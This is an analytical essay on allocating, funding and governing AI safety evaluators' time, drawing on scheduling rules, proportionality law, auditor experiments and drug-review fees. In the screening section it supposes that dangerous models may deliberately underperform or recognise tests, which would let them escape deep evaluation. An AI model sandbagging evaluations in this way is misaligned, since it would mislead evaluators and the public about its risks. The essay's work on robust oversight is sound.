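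| Order | Cost of waiting for A | Cost of waiting for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 8 weeks × 6 = 48 | 2 weeks × 4 = 8 | 56 |
| A first | 6 weeks × 6 = 36 | 8 weeks × 4 = 32 | 68 |

B should go first, although A is more urgent week by week. Multiplying each delay by weekly urgency gives 12 if B goes first and A waits two weeks, and 24 if A goes first and B waits six weeks. This order follows what operations researchers call Smith's rule, which starts with the job that has the highest ratio of weekly urgency to testing time. The ratio is 1 for A and 2 for B.

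Short checks on repairs will often come first under this rule, so evaluators have good reason to keep a few days free for them. Developers could game the rule by understating how long a test will take or by splitting one large job into several small ones. Evaluators should therefore use their own time estimates.

The rule doesn't suit a model with a fixed launch date. If the model in job A were due for release in six weeks and the evaluator did B first, only four weeks would be left for A. The evaluator would then have to weigh the loss from shortening A against the loss from delaying B. The order also depends on whose costs the evaluator counts. When a launch is waiting for a test, most of the cost of delay may be the developer's lost sales. Ranking jobs by those sales would produce much the same order as an auction.

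### Starting with cheap tests

An evaluator can often find out which models deserve more time by starting with a quick test. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) develop this idea from EU law, which requires regulators to match their demands to their aims. Their paper came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of them work, but the views are their own.

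Under the legal principle of proportionality, a required test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. To ensure this, Mougan and colleagues want tests to be realistic, able to detect changes in a model's performance, closely tied to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would be as informative, so a five-week test isn't necessary if a two-week test would provide the same information. A test is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what it reveals. The burden includes the staff and computing power the test requires and any intrusion into the developer's business.

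Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap. It shows the model the relevant pieces of code, including flaws planted there. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but evaluators have to set up several connected systems.
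- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence. It also appears to cost the most.

A regulator could ask for HonestCyberEval first and require the others only if the results suggested a higher risk. AISI's three tiers in 2024 worked similarly.

Screening models with a quick test first can save evaluators a lot of time. Suppose they face 100 models over several years, of which 20 are dangerous. A quick test takes half a week and a deep one takes four weeks, so testing every model deeply would take 400 weeks. If the quick test flags 19 of the dangerous models and 10 of the harmless ones, testing all 100 quickly and the 29 flagged ones deeply takes 166 weeks, and leaves one dangerous model among the 71 that don't get a deep test.

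This depends on models doing their best in the screening test. If half of the dangerous models underperform on purpose, or the testers fail to draw out their abilities, the evaluators will clear 10 dangerous models along with 70 harmless ones, so one in eight cleared models will be dangerous. Mougan and colleagues say that a model's failure to show an ability should be convincing and unambiguous before anyone relies on it, which will be hard to establish for models that can recognise a test. Evaluators could check their screening by giving deep tests to a few randomly chosen models that they cleared.

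The paper doesn't provide a formula for the last step, deciding when a test is worth its burden. Mougan and colleagues call this an open challenge that will always involve some judgement. They weigh the burden on the developer whose model is being tested, but not on other developers waiting for the same evaluator. When developers share evaluators, a five-week test also means giving up whatever the evaluators would have found in five weeks of testing elsewhere.

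### Disputed claims on evaluators' time

Established developers have a strong claim to evaluators' time because they usually train the most capable models. They also have large safety teams, so an outside evaluator may find less that is new. A week of outside testing could reveal more at a newcomer with two safety staff, provided that its model is capable enough to be dangerous. METR has drafted a template safety policy for developers behind the frontier, who would run lighter evaluations at first and more intensive ones once certain conditions no longer hold. Evaluators could divide their time in the same way. Mougan and colleagues would also weigh a test's burden against the developer's size and consider how far the developer's constraints are self-inflicted. A tight launch date that the developer chose would presumably count for little.

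Competition is another reason to give newcomers some access to evaluators. If business customers start to insist on outside tests, established developers could shut rivals out by booking all the evaluators' time. Reserving a few short slots for first-time applicants would prevent this and take up little of that time.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a stronger claim to testing before release than closed models do. Suppose a flaw would cause 2 units of harm a week for 50 weeks. If an evaluator finds it four weeks after a closed model's release, the developer can repair the model and prevent 92 of the 100 units. Testing before release would have prevented only 8 more. With an open-weight model, the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so testing before release could prevent all 100. The claim is much weaker if equally capable models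 are already available to download, because one more adds little harm.

Evaluators often get open-weight models only after release. In February 2026 NIST sought companies that could quickly host newly released open-weight models for CAISI to test, as Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. METR tested two such models in autumn 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Testing after release is too late to influence that release, but evaluators can use the results to warn network owners and help the developer decide whether to publish the next version.

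Evaluating a foreign model can be useful even if the developer ignores the results. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and US agencies can use the findings when deciding what software to allow. Officials may also want to know how advanced a rival country's AI is, and NIST lists understanding international AI competition among the purposes of CAISI's agreements with developers. That information may be valuable, but gathering it is not the same as averting harm from a release. An institute that does both should report the time spent on each separately, so that outsiders can see how much is left for safety.

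For AISI, almost every important model is foreign. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Britain has no major AI developers. It describes reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A careful ranking of models by risk is of limited use if another government can block access to the top-ranked model.

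Minor updates deserve little time on average, but version numbers don't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is. A month after AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, a newer version completed a second cyber range that the original had not. Evaluators could catch many such cases by running quick automated tests on every update, and in-depth tests only when the scores jump or the developer has removed a safeguard. If evaluators skipped everything called an update, developers would have a reason to label larger changes as updates.

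Models used only inside a company also have a claim on evaluator time, even though the public can't use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Such testing suits products like cars and toys, whose main danger is to the buyer, but an AI agent can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. METR's periodic assessments of whole companies cover internal models. These assessments leave less time for testing individual launches, but they may protect the public better if internal models are far ahead of released ones.

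### How evaluators say they choose

The AI Safety Institute (2024) has published the clearest criteria for choosing which models to test. In February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers, it said it lacked the capacity to test all released models. It chose models by their estimated risk of harmful capabilities, using measures such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. It considered both open and closed models and focused on the most advanced. It planned to make its estimates more rigorous and kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

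Training compute is a reasonable first filter because it is known before training starts. But developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore uses compute only to set a minimum tier. Benchmarks, and then tests of dangerous capabilities, can raise that tier. The most reliable of these measures also takes the most resources, which is another reason to start with tests that take fewer.

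NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements gives no criteria for choosing which models to test. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered "major new models" but did not include all frontier companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The executive order of June 2026 sets a threshold for the government's cyber testing, but it is classified. The White House said in August that it had finalised its testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

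In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model itself, either to judge compliance when the information from the developer isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The article doesn't set an order of priority among models that qualify. Mougan and colleagues, who deal with the tests that developers must run, don't set one either.

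METR's list of evaluations includes no rule for choosing models either, although METR refers to a separate set of principles for working with AI companies. The list contains 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR worked with OpenAI, Anthropic or both on 12 of them, and produced the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement. The focus on two companies may reflect which developers offered access as much as METR's view of the risk.

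More money has not led METR to cover more launches. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but by late November it had published only two pre-release evaluations that year. Its other work included four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and exercises testing how well Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents. These choices fit its preference for assessing whole companies, but a developer that METR hasn't tested can't tell from this list whether METR considered its model safe enough to skip, couldn't get access or was too busy.

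## Who should pay for shared evaluation and who should run it

Who funds an evaluator affects how many people it can hire, how many developers ask for its time and how freely it can report bad news. These effects often conflict. If developers pay for their own tests, they help keep evaluators in business but also gain influence over them. If a government pays for everything, developers lose that influence but have no reason to limit how much of evaluators' time they use. Someone also has to manage the money, and the best choice for that role may not be the payer.

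### Five sources of money

| Source | Supply of evaluation | Crowding | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Depends on the government's budget | Tests are free to developers, so the evaluator must ration | The government of the day |
| Philanthropy | Can start quickly and stop quickly | As with taxation | Donors' priorities |
| Direct payment by the developer tested | Grows with what developers want | The price limits requests | Fear of losing the client |
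| User fees paid to a common body | Grows with the number of tests | The fee limits requests | The body's need for fee income |
| Pooled levy | Grows with whatever the levy taxes | An extra test is free, so the pool must ration | Whoever controls the pool |

A user fee and a levy can raise the same amount from a developer but lead it to behave differently. Suppose a developer pays 12 a year. Skipping a test saves it 4 if it pays a fee of 4 for each of three tests, but nothing if it owes a fixed levy of 12. So while testing is voluntary, a fee discourages some tests that would have protected the public, and a levy doesn't. But a levy doesn't relieve crowding, so the pool needs another way to ration evaluators' time, such as risk tiers.

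Taxes are a good way to fund the part of evaluation that protects people who aren't customers of any AI developer. Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund AI tests as they fund measurement standards, through institutes that can pay enough to recruit leading professionals. They want the law to protect these institutes from developers, but it would also have to protect them from the government. CAISI doesn't depend on developers for its budget, yet it stopped publishing its assessments when White House officials told it to.

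Philanthropy allows METR to refuse payment from developers. But in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a larger system. Donations also don't rise automatically when developers release more models.

Direct payment can expand supply fastest, because an evaluator with paying clients can hire without waiting for a budget or a grant. OpenAI's offer to pay evaluators whatever the result removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still soften its findings to get the next contract. For this reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators avoid both payments that depend on the outcome and significant commercial ties with the developers they assess.

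Changing who pays evaluators removes only one source of pressure on them. As *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, they depend on developers' goodwill for access, and an unpaid evaluator can lose access too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that trustworthy risk assessment benefits when assessors have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. It describes a call by more than 350 researchers and advocates for a legal safe harbour to protect people doing safety research in the public interest. A safe harbour would help most with released models, which outsiders can already use, but it wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased ones.

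### Evidence on who pays the tester

Direct payment is most dangerous when the developer also chooses the tester. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies as an example in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the top ratings given to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

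A developer that shops around for evaluators can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If an outside body assigns one evaluator, a flawed model gets a clean report 20% of the time. If the developer can hire three and publish only the most favourable report, the model gets a clean report $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, of the time, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Requiring developers to disclose every test they commission would remove much of this advantage without changing who pays.

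The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some industrial plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for some of the plants in a two-year experiment. The sample contained 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports studies of development programmes. Of these, 240 kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four features:

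- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies checked a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the main air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants.

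The features of the new system probably reinforced one another. Suppose a false clean report earns an auditor repeat business worth 5, but the auditor loses 20 if it is caught. If checks cover 10% of reports, the expected loss is 2, so lying is still profitable. Checks would have to cover more than 25% of reports to deter it. If the auditor can't win repeat business from the plant, a false report earns nothing and checking 10% is enough. But because the plants got all these changes together, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from central payment alone.

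Gujarat's system would be harder to run for AI. An inspector can measure a chimney again with the same kind of instrument, but two competent, honest teams can disagree about what a model can do. Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable, but few evaluators can test for deception. A bonus for accuracy requires a known right answer. A separate team could create one by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing whether the evaluators find it. Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's plants, while most AI developers can still avoid them.

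*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator earns money from the companies it scores. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In one version, the evaluator sells extra submissions and early access to new tests. Extra submissions let a developer enter several variants of its model and keep the best score, and early access gives it a better idea of which abilities the test rewards.

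Dave and colleagues ran this version with simulated developers that followed fixed rules and with ones controlled by a language model. An index of market concentration that runs from 0 to 1 rose by 0.041 over 30 runs with fixed rules and fell by 0.029 over two runs with language models. They consider neither effect established. In the two language-model runs, the gap between published scores and what customers received also widened by about 0.01. The sizes of these changes depend on the numbers built into the simulation, which covers a commercial leaderboard, not safety testing before release.

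The advantage of repeated submissions doesn't depend on the simulation, however. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten tries will on average be nearly 8 points above the model's true level. Dave and colleagues cite the case of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer might prefer to report the lowest score instead.

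### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled levy called the AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI development, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

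In their July 2025 proposal, Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each top company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on the companies' capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They compared these payments with the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies.

Spending has grown so much since then that the same rate would raise far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026).

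| Base for the levy | Spending | Yield at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| One top company, 2025 estimate | $19–100 billion | $9.5–50 million |
| Amazon, later 2026 plan | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Four companies, 2026 plans | $725 billion | $362.5 million |
| One-fifth of those plans | $145 billion | $72.5 million |

The four companies' $362.5 million would be about four times AISI's annual budget. Deep testing might need up to 500 specialists. If each cost $400,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the fund could pay all 500 and have over $160 million left for computing power. For some years, hiring specialists would probably be harder than paying them.

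But the estimate of $10 million to $50 million uses companies' total capital spending, while the proposed levy would apply to spending on general-purpose AI development. The total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud services and data centres that run finished models for customers. If only a fifth went on development, the levy on the four companies would yield $72.5 million, less than AISI's budget. The companies would also have a reason to classify as little spending as possible as AI development, and outsiders would find their classifications hard to check.

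Capital spending also misses much of what some developers spend. A developer that rents computing power records the rent as a running cost, so the levy would fall on the cloud company that built the data centre. Amazon could then owe more than a developer whose models pose a greater risk. Taxing rent as well would close this gap but count some data centres twice, when a cloud company builds them and again when a developer rents them. Each developer's spending on owned or rented computing power for research and training would be a better base, though companies seldom publish it.

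Even a well-measured base can change too quickly. The four companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025, and no evaluator can train specialists that fast. A sharp fall would be worse because it could force the fund to dismiss them. Averaging the base over several years and keeping a reserve would help. Spending in 2025 was $410 billion, so the average for 2025 and 2026 is $567.5 billion, which would yield about $284 million.

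The levy is unlikely to discourage investment, since it adds only $500 to each $1 million of spending. Getting everyone to pay is harder. A voluntary fund encourages free riding, so Kalkar and colleagues want a law that compels payment. They would base the arrangement on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The Board is funded by compulsory fees on companies and broker-dealers, and a federal regulator approves its budget.

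Kalkar and colleagues also compare some less compulsory schemes. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and the motor industry, and has separate committees to conduct research and to review it. A fund for AI evaluation could copy that separation even if taxpayers and developers both contributed.

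### The US drug regulator's user fees

The longest-running comparable user fee is the one drug companies pay to the FDA. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies help pay for the review of their applications, and the agency commits to targets for review times. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Congress renews the programme every five years, after the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry.

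The fees let the FDA roughly double its drug-review staff, from about 1,300 in 1992 to about 2,500 in 2004. The Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The additional reviewers plausibly contributed to the fall, but the trend alone doesn't show how much of it came from the fees.

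The effect on safety is less clear. The same report found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is small, and one more withdrawal would have changed either figure noticeably. The choice of years also matters a great deal, since the rate was 1.6% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 but 5.3% for those approved from 1997 to 2000.

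*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers sometimes hurried. FDA staff disputed the underlying data. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew took at most 56,000. Both findings could be right, because a programme can be worthwhile overall even if its deadlines cause avoidable mistakes.

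An AI evaluator that took fees should therefore avoid promising a verdict by a certain date. It could instead promise to start within a certain time or assign a certain number of staff. Lawmakers should also let it spend the fees on work after release. The original drug fees paid only for review before approval, and until 2002 Congress did not allow the FDA to spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale.

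User fees would also work much better if the law required testing, since AI developers, unlike drug companies, could otherwise avoid the fee by skipping the review.

### When a congestion charge pays for its own capacity

A charge on developers that use evaluators at busy times could discourage requests and also help pay for evaluation capacity. In *Highway Benefits* (1962), Herbert Mohring and Mitchell Harwitz showed that under certain conditions the right congestion charge for a road raises exactly enough to build the right amount of road.

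The same reasoning can apply to evaluation. Let $V$ be the number of models tested in a year, $K$ the number of evaluation teams and $\rho$ the yearly cost of a team. Suppose crowding costs each developer $aV/K$ because its tests are shorter or later. One more model adds $a/K$ to the cost of each of the $V$ models, or $aV/K$ in total. That is the harm the extra model does to others, so it is the right charge. The charges together raise

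$$V \times \frac{aV}{K} = \frac{aV^2}{K}.$$

The best number of teams makes the total cost of crowding and staff, $aV^2/K + \rho K$, as small as possible. This happens when

$$\frac{aV^2}{K^2} = \rho, \quad\text{so that}\quad \frac{aV^2}{K} = \rho K.$$

The left side of the last equation is the revenue from the charge and the right side is the cost of the teams. Suppose there are 12 models, $a$ is 2 and each team costs 8. Then it is best to have six teams, which cost 48 in total, and a charge of 4 per model also raises 48.

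Comparing what the charge raises with what the teams cost can also show whether to hire more. With only four teams, the right charge would rise to 6 and raise 72, far more than their cost of 32, which is a sign that more teams would be worth paying for. With eight teams, the charge would fall to 3 and raise 36, well short of their cost of 64.

The result depends on conditions that evaluation may not meet. One is that doubling the number of teams doubles the cost, but evaluators also need test suites and secure facilities whose cost barely depends on how many models they test. If the suites and facilities add 24 a year in the example, the total cost is 72 and the charge covers only two-thirds of it. Another is that the evaluator can adjust its capacity smoothly, but training specialists takes so long that developers might pay high charges for years before they saw any improvement.

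The public's interest in thorough tests causes a larger problem. Suppose crowding causes the public a loss of $6V/K$ per model, on top of the developer's own loss. The best number of teams is then 12, at a cost of 96. A charge for the harm that developers do to one another would be only 2 per model and raise 24, a quarter of the teams' cost. The evaluator could also charge developers for the public's loss, which would raise the full 96 but might persuade more of them to skip the test.

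A congestion charge could therefore supplement a levy or a public budget, but probably not replace either. It makes most sense where the law requires a test and several developers want to run theirs in the same few weeks.

### A government institute or a developers' club

Whoever pays, someone has to hire evaluators, divide their time and decide what to publish. A government institute can work with classified information, keep its tests secret and serve developers without competing for their business. It also answers to the public, at least in principle. But it is subject to political control, and its pay scales may be too low for the specialists it needs. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that approves evaluators may need protection from political shifts and government salary caps. An institute that does the testing may need the same protection.

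Developers could instead run the pool themselves. James Buchanan, in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), analysed how many members should share a good that becomes crowded. Each new member spreads the fixed cost more thinly but leaves less room for the rest. Suppose a shared facility and test suite cost 48 a year, and each member causes crowding that costs every member 3. With $n$ members, each one bears

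$$\frac{48}{n} + 3n.$$

This comes to 30 with two members, 25 with three, 24 with four and 24.6 with five, so the best club has four members. The best size depends as much on crowding as on the cost of the facility. If AI tools reduced crowding from 3 to 0.75, the best club would have eight members.

A developers' club has good technical knowledge and a steady source of money, and it can exclude companies that don't pay. But its members would choose its size to suit themselves. In the example, a fifth member would make the other four worse off by 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total. Unless the newcomer compensated them, they would refuse to admit it even if testing its model were worth far more than 2.4 to the public. Members might also prefer not to look for problems they all share. A club is therefore better suited to sharing test software and secure facilities than to deciding which findings the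 public sees.

### An international consortium

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues propose a body that would include both developers and outside evaluators (*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, 2023). They argue that the present system has too few kinds of evaluator, spends effort in the wrong places and discourages people from sharing what they know. In September 2023 they could list only six outside organisations that tested frontier models for large-scale risks.

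A central consortium could also simplify negotiations. If five developers, six evaluators and four regulators each dealt directly with every member of the other two groups, there would be 74 relationships. If each dealt only with the consortium, there would be 15. The consortium could also share costs between governments, which would reduce free riding.

However, the members of a consortium don't necessarily control it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined three joint tests run by the international network of government AI institutes between November 2024 and July 2025. They recorded which of the ten institutes designed the tests and which ran the models. The tests covered general knowledge, safety in several languages, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents.

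| Institute | Tests with a recorded role | Tests led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea and EU AI Office | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada and Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led a joint test also ran models in it. Kenya's part in the design grew over time, and in the 2025 test of AI agents it wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. In that test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice mistakes in these languages had little control over the scoring, although Adan and colleagues say their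 records can't show that this caused the errors.

National wealth doesn't fully explain who had control, since Canada's role was close to Kenya's. Both countries may have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis. The records come from published reports, which may leave out some of what participants did. These records are good evidence that an institute can take part in a joint test without gaining the means to repeat it, but weaker evidence that anyone kept the institutes from doing more.

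Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a joint test, have direct access to the models and be free to publish separately. This would be fairly easy with models that anyone can download, such as the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models used in the first two exercises. But if ten institutes had direct access to an unreleased model, it could leak from any of them. Developers would probably object, and their governments might too, since the White House has reportedly asked US companies to keep new models from British testers. A consortium could start by sharing tests and working on released models, and leave most pre-release testing to national institutes.

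### A market of accredited evaluators

Several accredited evaluators could compete to do the tests while a public body sets the standard they must meet. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, support such a market, with accreditation, public tools and a body that introduces evaluators to developers. They also distinguish four ways to develop new tests: government can do it alone, government can work with contractors, outsiders can do it with grants, or the AI developers can do it themselves. The work can be divided, so a government could write the secret tests for weapons knowledge itself and give grants for less sensitive ones.

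US states have begun to create such markets. The final version of SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to hire them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five evaluators. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce.

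Accreditation alone doesn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, so Kalkar and colleagues would separate it from assignment and payment. One body would accredit evaluators and check the quality of their work. A fund with its own governing board would collect compulsory fees, assign evaluators and pay them. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or gap in its qualifications but couldn't choose the replacement. The fund would compare bids on price only after checking that they met the technical requirements. It would pay evaluators for following an agreed plan, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding extra failures.

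The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests, incidents, shared methods and new evaluators. This reserve is important because competing firms have little reason to pay for methods their rivals can use. But most of the bodies the plan requires don't exist yet, and several of its proponents work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from compulsory fees.

Rotating assessors is another safeguard, but it uses up their time. Koivula and Tlaie would move assessors away from a company after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that new evaluators then have to learn the developer's systems. If that takes four weeks, a team that moves every 12 weeks loses a third of its time, while one that moves every 48 weeks loses a twelfth. Frequent rotation may therefore take too much time while evaluators are scarce.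 Having colleagues who don't work with the developer review the findings would take less.

A market protects the public from one evaluator's mistakes only if developers use several evaluators. In 2026, Meta and Google both had incidents during tests by Irregular, which shows how several developers can be exposed to problems at the same evaluator.

On balance, the best arrangement would be a compulsory levy and an independent fund that assigns accredited evaluators, with classified work left to government institutes. The levy would provide steady funding without discouraging tests, and the fund would prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators. The evidence for separating evaluators from developers is fairly good, but nobody has tried the whole arrangement for AI, and it could fail if the fund's managers came to depend on the industry for advice and later jobs.

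### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Any such pool also needs rules that its users will respect. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared resources successfully for generations, including Swiss villagers with Alpine pastures and Spanish farmers with irrigation canals, and identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. Evaluator time resembles a village pasture in some ways, so her principles are useful for checking how developers share that time now.

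| Principle | Do present arrangements meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and how much | Partly. Agreements name the parties, but public documents rarely say how much time each gets |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Mostly not. British taxpayers pay for tests that protect people everywhere |
| A say for users in making the rules | Partly. Developers negotiate their own terms, but other users and the public have little say |
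| Monitoring of use and of the resource | No. Outsiders can't see staff hours or requests that evaluators refused |
| Penalties that start small and grow | No. Evaluators can complain or withdraw, with little in between |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No. No neutral body decides disputes over access or redactions |
| Freedom to organise without government interference | Partly. Private evaluators have it, but CAISI can't publish its assessments |
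| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Partly. National institutes have an international network, but it doesn't share out evaluators' time |

Monitoring would be the easiest gap to close. If evaluators published the staff weeks they spent on each model, developers could see whether that time was divided fairly. For disputes, Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator to decide what information a developer must provide and a panel of qualified evaluators to review contested findings.

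Ostrom's cases differ from AI evaluation in two ways. Villagers who overuse their pasture suffer when the grass runs out, but much of the harm from a badly tested model falls on people outside the industry. So rules that suit all the developers could still be bad for the public. Exclusion is also a weaker threat to developers than to villagers, who can't easily do without the pasture.

Excluding a developer for repeatedly giving access late would also hurt the public, because the pool would not test the developer's next model. It would be better to keep testing the developer's models and escalate the penalties, first publishing the delay, then raising the levy, and finally imposing a fine.
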